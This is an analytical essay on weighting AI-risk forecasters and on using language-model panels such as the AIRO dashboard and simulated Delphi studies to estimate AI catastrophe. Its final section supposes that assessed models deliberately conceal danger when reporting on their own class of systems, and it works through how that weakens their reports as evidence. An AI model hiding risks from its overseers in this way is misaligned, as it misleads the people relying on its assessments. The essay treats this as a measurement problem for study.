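The grade depends on the method of averaging. The February figures ranged from 58% to 66% when Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, but averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering benchmark, was 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the scenario's forecast. The scenario can't be scored for calibration because it described one possible future in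 detail, without probabilities. But it was closer to events than most of the panels were, which is some reason to take its reasoning about speed seriously.

### What a good record on AI progress shows

The case for reweighting rests on three assumptions, each weaker than it looks: that these differences in accuracy are larger than luck would produce, that they come from lasting insight, and that the same insight improves long-range estimates.

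The four AI questions in the tournament amount to fewer than four independent tests of the forecasters. On each question, experts gave the actual outcome 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four results were independent and each group were a single forecaster, the rule for updating mixture weights would multiply the four ratios and favour the experts by 65 to 1. But all four results depended on how quickly language models improved. If the correlation between the results is 0.6, they count as only about 1.4 independent questions, and the ratio falls to 4.4 to 1.

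Cooke's calibration score has the same problem. Suppose ten benchmark results all exceed a forecaster's medians, and four of them also exceed her 95th percentiles. If the ten results are independent, her score is 0.00016, low enough to exclude her from almost any performance-weighted pool. If they amount to only two independent results, her score is 0.26.

Reweighting after a period of fast AI progress also gives more weight to people who always expect fast progress. Suppose that one forecaster in ten has real insight into AI, and the rest are split evenly between people who expect rapid progress in everything and people who expect slow progress in everything. After a fast period, the insightful forecasters and those who always expect rapid progress have equally good records, so only 18% of the people with good records have any insight. Forecasts about a slow-moving field, such as hydrogen,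 or about a slow period in AI would help distinguish the two groups.

An organiser should ask for fresh forecasts before reweighting anyone, because the old ones may be out of date. Supporters of reweighting can argue that if AI keeps advancing quickly, a habitual optimist's date for AGI will be better than a cautious person's, whatever the reason for the optimist's earlier success. That is a fair point about the next few years, but everyone on the panel can see the trend. Forecasters who were too slow should move their own dates, and many have. The superforecasters in LEAP now have a median AGI date of 2047, compared with the experts' 2050. Giving them less weight because of their tournament record would therefore move a pooled date later, although that record shows they had underestimated progress.

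Choosing winners afterwards exaggerates their skill as well. Among 100 forecasters with identical ability, the luckiest will typically finish about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. A better estimate of a forecaster's lasting advantage is

observed advantage × k ÷ (k + v)

where k is the effective number of independent questions, and v is the variance due to luck on one question divided by the variance in true skill. If v is 10, a forecaster keeps 12% of her lead after 1.4 effective questions and two-thirds of it after 20. The organiser can reduce the problem further by naming the scoring rule and the questions before any of them resolve.

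For catastrophic risk, the weakest assumption behind reweighting is that forecasters who do better on short-range questions also have better insight into the chance of catastrophe. A forecaster's estimate of the risk combines her view of how fast AI will advance with her view of what would follow, and benchmark results test only the first. The sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration disagreed mainly about the second, so learning who was better at predicting MATH scores would do little to settle their dispute.

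### How far the weights should move

Equal weights are not neutral either, because they assume that a forecaster's record has no relevance at all. A hierarchical prior allows for the possibility that it has some. In addition to the weights, the organiser chooses a probability c that whichever group forecast AI progress better also forecasts catastrophe better. With two groups, the weight for one of them is

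c × (its weight from the record) + (1 − c) × ½

The benchmark results change the weight each forecaster gets from their track record. They do not change c, because they show who was right about benchmarks but not whether being right about benchmarks predicts accuracy on other questions.

If each group in the tournament counts as one forecaster, the equally weighted average of their medians for extinction from AI by 2100 (about 3% for experts and 0.4% for superforecasters) is 1.7%. The table shows how it changes with the experts' better record on the four AI questions:

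| Independent tests in the record | c = 100% | c = 50% | c = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (65 to 1 for the experts) | 3.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 1.4 (4.4 to 1) | 2.5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1 (2.8 to 1) | 2.3% | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Even the most extreme choice less than doubles the estimate. A c of 10% seems generous for benchmark scores and extinction, and at that value the number of tests hardly matters. For AGI dates, a c of 50% or more is defensible, but the two groups' dates are now so close that the weights make little difference.

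For estimates of catastrophe, updating the beliefs that the record tested is more useful than reweighting the forecasters. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% if AI progress is slow and 0.4% if it is fast, a concerned expert puts it at 5% and 30%, and both give fast progress a 20% chance. Their overall estimates are 0.16% and 10%. If recent events persuade both to raise the chance of fast progress to 60%, the sceptic moves to 0.28% and the concerned expert to 20%. Their equally weighted average doubles from 5.1% to 10.1%. If the organiser had instead kept the old estimates and given more weight to whichever expert had the better benchmark record, the average would have risen if that was the concerned expert and fallen if it was the sceptic.

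Evidence about c should arrive in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions resolve and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare short-range accuracy with accuracy over five to eight years. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this 9% and superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Such questions still mostly test views about the speed of AI progress. To learn whose estimates of catastrophe deserve more weight, organisers would need to score forecasts about what happens once capable systems exist: how often they evade their operators' control, whether companies' safeguards hold up under attack, and how quickly governments respond to a serious incident.

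## Language models as a panel that can be asked continuously

Consulting a human panel again can be slow and expensive. LEAP's organisers waited about nine months before repeating their first question. A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Language models can answer on the day new evidence arrives. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used simulated experts to repeat a ransomware study first done with human experts, and one run took 11 minutes and cost $11. Simulated experts also don't drop out, and they have no access to their earlier answers unless the organiser supplies them.

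### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts from four language models. The institute picks the eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and takes only one from each model family. The first four came from two companies, OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Fable 5.1 and Opus 5).

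AIRO runs every week. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The published figure is the unweighted median of the four answers, for deadlines from six months ahead to 2100. These were the figures on 10 September 2026, beside the answers LEAP's experts had given to a similar question that spring:

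| AI catastrophe by | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

AIRO estimated an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, and LEAP's experts estimated 4.2%. Subtracting each panel's figure for AI leaves about 2.5% and 2.2% for all other causes. The subtraction is only approximate because the figures are medians, but the gap between the two panels seems to come mainly from their estimates of AI risk.

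The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The middle two forecasts must average 6%, and since neither can exceed 7.5%, both are at least 4.5%. Opus 5's forecast was therefore at least 3 percentage points below the other three.

AIRO put the chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months at 0.01%, so a year without one should lower the 2030 figure only from 0.47% to 0.46%. Any larger movement needs another cause, such as news, different search results, a change of model, or random differences between runs. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the extinction question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, five times each. Random differences between runs made up 46% of the variance in single answers but only 15% of the variance in averages of five. An organiser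 should therefore ask each model several times a week and publish the spread.

### Forecasts tied to a capability index

AIRO also includes a revision rule. In September, the models' median forecast for the highest score on the capability index on 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then forecast the risk again on the condition that the score would reach the 75th percentile of that model's forecast, a level it had given a 25% chance of being exceeded. Under that condition, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise it from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

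A coherent forecaster must offset that rise by lowering the forecast for some other scores. If the forecast rises linearly with the score, and high and low scores are equally likely, a score at the 25th percentile should lower the forecast to about 0.27%.

The rule is easier to check than most because its deadline is near. But only a new model can raise the highest score, and AIRO's selection rule would normally add that model to the panel. If the figure is 0.67% in March 2027, the cause could be either the evidence of faster progress or the new model's different opinion.

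### When a new model joins the panel

Suppose the two middle forecasts for 2050 were 5.5% and 6.5%, giving a median of 6%. Replacing one model could then change the median even on a day with no news. The median would rise to 6.75% if a new model at 7% replaced Opus 5, or fall to 4.25% if one at 3% replaced GPT-6 Astra instead.

Changing the language model can change the estimates substantially. Lorenz and Fritz gave simulated experts different professional backgrounds and found that experts running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same expert running on two different models differed by 4.8 points. A round of feedback cut the gap between experts to 0.5 points, but the gap between models only to 4.4. When asked how many criminal groups would carry out ransomware attacks if AI became highly capable, the simulated experts gave a median of 27 with GPT-5.1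 and 175 with Claude Opus 4.1. In a risk model that multiplies its parameters, replacing the lower estimate with the higher one would raise the estimated damage more than sixfold.

Replacing models might also push AIRO's figure upwards. Kauk found that the typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models costing $0.03 per million input tokens (units of text) to 13.2% for models costing $16. If price reflects capability, the estimate from a panel that always uses the most capable models could rise even if nothing in the world changed. However, newer models did not give clearly higher estimates than older ones, so the evidence for this drift is mixed.

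An organiser can measure the effect by running the old and new panels on the same information. With invented figures for a change of panel in December, the check might look like this:

| | September's evidence | December's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Old panel | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| New panel | 7.4% | 8.1% |

The published figure would rise from 6.0% to 8.1%, which multiplies the odds by 1.38. The new evidence raised the old panel's odds by a factor of 1.11, so the remaining factor of 1.25 comes from replacing the panel. The evidence raised the new panel's odds by a similar factor, 1.10, so the two panels differ mainly in their starting estimates.

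For this check, the organiser has to switch off web search and give every model the same file of documents several times. The difference between the old panel's two answers is the best measure of the new evidence's effect, because a new model's training data may include events after September. December's file should also contain the new model's test results, since its abilities are part of the new evidence. The organiser should run the check as soon as the new model arrives, before the old model's developer withdraws it.

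The replacement effect may reflect a more capable model's better analysis of the old evidence. In that case 8.1% is the better estimate, but readers should know that the danger did not grow by that much in three months. Statistical agencies handle a similar problem, changing the basket of goods in a price index, by linking the old series to the new one. AIRO could likewise publish a second series that changes only by the evidence factors. In this example, that series would be at 6.6% in December.

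Those factors could also be used to update a human panel's estimates between surveys. Multiplying the odds behind LEAP's 2% by 1.11 gives a probability of 2.2%, and the next survey wave would show whether the experts had moved by a similar amount. A constant bias in the models' odds would cancel out, as it does for a human expert.

### Testing simulated experts

The panels in *Scalable Delphi* follow the human Delphi method. Five simulated experts give answers, and another instance of the model summarises them between rounds. Nobody can observe the true value of most risks, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on related quantities they could check.

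In the first test, a panel of language models estimated one AI agent's hidden success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark from the other agents' results. Across three benchmarks, panels of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 missed by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results. Memory doesn't explain the panels' accuracy, because the same models missed by 13 to 19 points on one benchmark when they had to recall the results without any context. But the panellists were overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

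The panels' estimates also depended on the information provided. On Cybench, they correlated with the true values at 0.97 when the panels had full descriptions, but at −0.22 when Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the benchmark.

The simulated panels agreed well with human experts on some quantities and poorly on others. In a study of how much AI would help people develop malware, two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from the first human panel by only 5.0 points, and the Opus 4.1 panel differed from it by 12.8. The simulated panels stayed closest to humans near known baselines and diverged on distant extrapolations. In a repeat of a study on melting ice sheets, their median for sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming was about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. An estimate of AI catastrophe by 2050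 is also a distant extrapolation, so simulated panels may diverge from human experts there too.

In the ransomware study, the human experts estimated the average payment by victims who pay, starting from $550,000, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from $165,000, which is the average when victims who pay nothing are included. The one Opus expert that read the question as intended started at $575,000, then cut its answer to $275,000 after receiving the others' much lower estimates. Simulated experts can evidently conform to the group, as human experts can. The models' recorded reasoning revealed the misreading, and a second run with clearer wording removed it, whereas few organisers could afford to reconvene a human panel to correct such a mistake.

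The test most relevant to revising estimates over time was a rerun of the ice-sheet study with observations made after the original. The GPT-5.1 panel's medians fell by 11% to 28%. For 2300 under strong warming, the median fell from 1,178 mm to 941 mm. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that these drops were the right size. They look large for a few years of observations that stayed close to the earlier trend, though they could be reasonable if the original estimates were based on the ice melting much faster by now. A better test would give some panels irrelevant observations and others observations that support higher estimates. If all the estimates still fell, the panels would be reacting to the extra briefing rather than its content.

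### The claim of parity with superforecasters

Part of the case for trusting AIRO comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark of questions about future events. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

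For Cassi's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a difference at least as large as the observed one would often arise by chance if the two were equally accurate. This doesn't show that they are. Cassi's system also breaks each question into parts, retrieves and filters sources, and combines several models, so its record may not apply to the four models on AIRO's panel.

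Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected a week later. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, and that the superforecasters hardly updated and worked largely alone, although they normally do better in teams. It also questions whether AI systems were forecasting or mostly copying market prices, since the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

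More recent results weaken the first objection. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten current professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had a clear lead of 20 points. The best systems now seem roughly level with strong human forecasters on this kind of question.

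The copying objection is stronger for AI risk. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries on ForecastBench did significantly worse than the market price they had been given. On the benchmark's scale, where always answering 50% scores 50, the institute's baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, both scored higher. No comparable market price exists for an AI catastrophe by 2050, and the nearest substitute is a published expert survey.

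*The Copier Line* also describes a score that changed without any new forecasts. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published result on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts dated from 2024. The scale depends on how difficult the whole pool of questions is, and the pool had become harder.

### Shared sources and rare events

The median estimate from the models in Kauk's study was a 10% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment, and the middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. For the AI researchers who had answered the question, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. The question has no deadline, so the 10% is not comparable with AIRO's figures. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources appeared in 18% of the models' explanations, and Kauk thinks their answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Estimates differed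 less between newer models than between older ones.

A narrow range of estimates is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. If the errors of AIRO's four models have a correlation of 0.8, the models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters under the earlier formula. Combining models can still help where their errors differ. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested 15 models on 254 prediction-market questions and found that a weighted combination beat each individual model. But learning the weights took 160 resolved questions, and there are no resolved questions about AI catastrophe.

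Web search adds another kind of overlap. AIRO's models can find LEAP's published 2% and AIRO's own figure from the week before. Anyone who averages AIRO with LEAP may then count the experts twice, and if LEAP's experts read AIRO, the overlap will grow with each wave. The institute could block pages that report risk estimates from the models' searches and check the sources the models list, but it cannot remove what they learned in training.

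Success on ForecastBench also provides little evidence about small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5% to many events that each have a 5% chance. Her expected Brier score, the average squared error, is worse than if she had given 5% by (0.05 − 0.005)², or about 0.002. On market questions, Cassi's system and the superforecasters differed by 0.005, which was too little to reliably tell them apart. A system could therefore understate the probability of rare dangers tenfold and still appear to match the superforecasters.

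### When the assessed systems supply the assessment

AIRO's models estimate the danger of the class of systems they belong to, and their developers decide how to train them to discuss that danger. A company that sells AI has a commercial interest in reassuring answers, and a change in how it trains its models could shift the dashboard's estimates even if the risk stayed the same.

Deliberate deception would be a more serious problem, because models might be most likely to hide a danger when it is real. Suppose an honest model has a 20% chance of reporting a low risk if catastrophe is coming and a 90% chance if it is not. A low report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.22 and lowers a reader's estimate from 5% to 1.2%. Now suppose that, if catastrophe is coming, there is a 50% chance that the model conceals it by always reporting a low risk. The chance of a low report if catastrophe is coming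 rises to 60%, the likelihood ratio becomes 0.67, and the reader should lower the estimate only to 3.4%. An alarming report loses less of its value as evidence, because its likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 4, which still raises the estimate from 5% to 17%.

Kauk's results show no obvious sign of such concealment. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of answers, and the more expensive models gave higher risk estimates. But a model that repeats published opinion would produce the same pattern, so these answers cannot show whether a model would report a danger that only it could detect.

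AIRO could depend less on two developers by adding models from other companies, including some with open weights, which anyone can download and keep. Lorenz and Fritz found two such models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, about as accurate as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 in the benchmark tests. No company can withdraw or retrain a downloaded copy, so the institute could also run the same open models on each new file of evidence for years, as a fixed reference while the rest of the panel changes.
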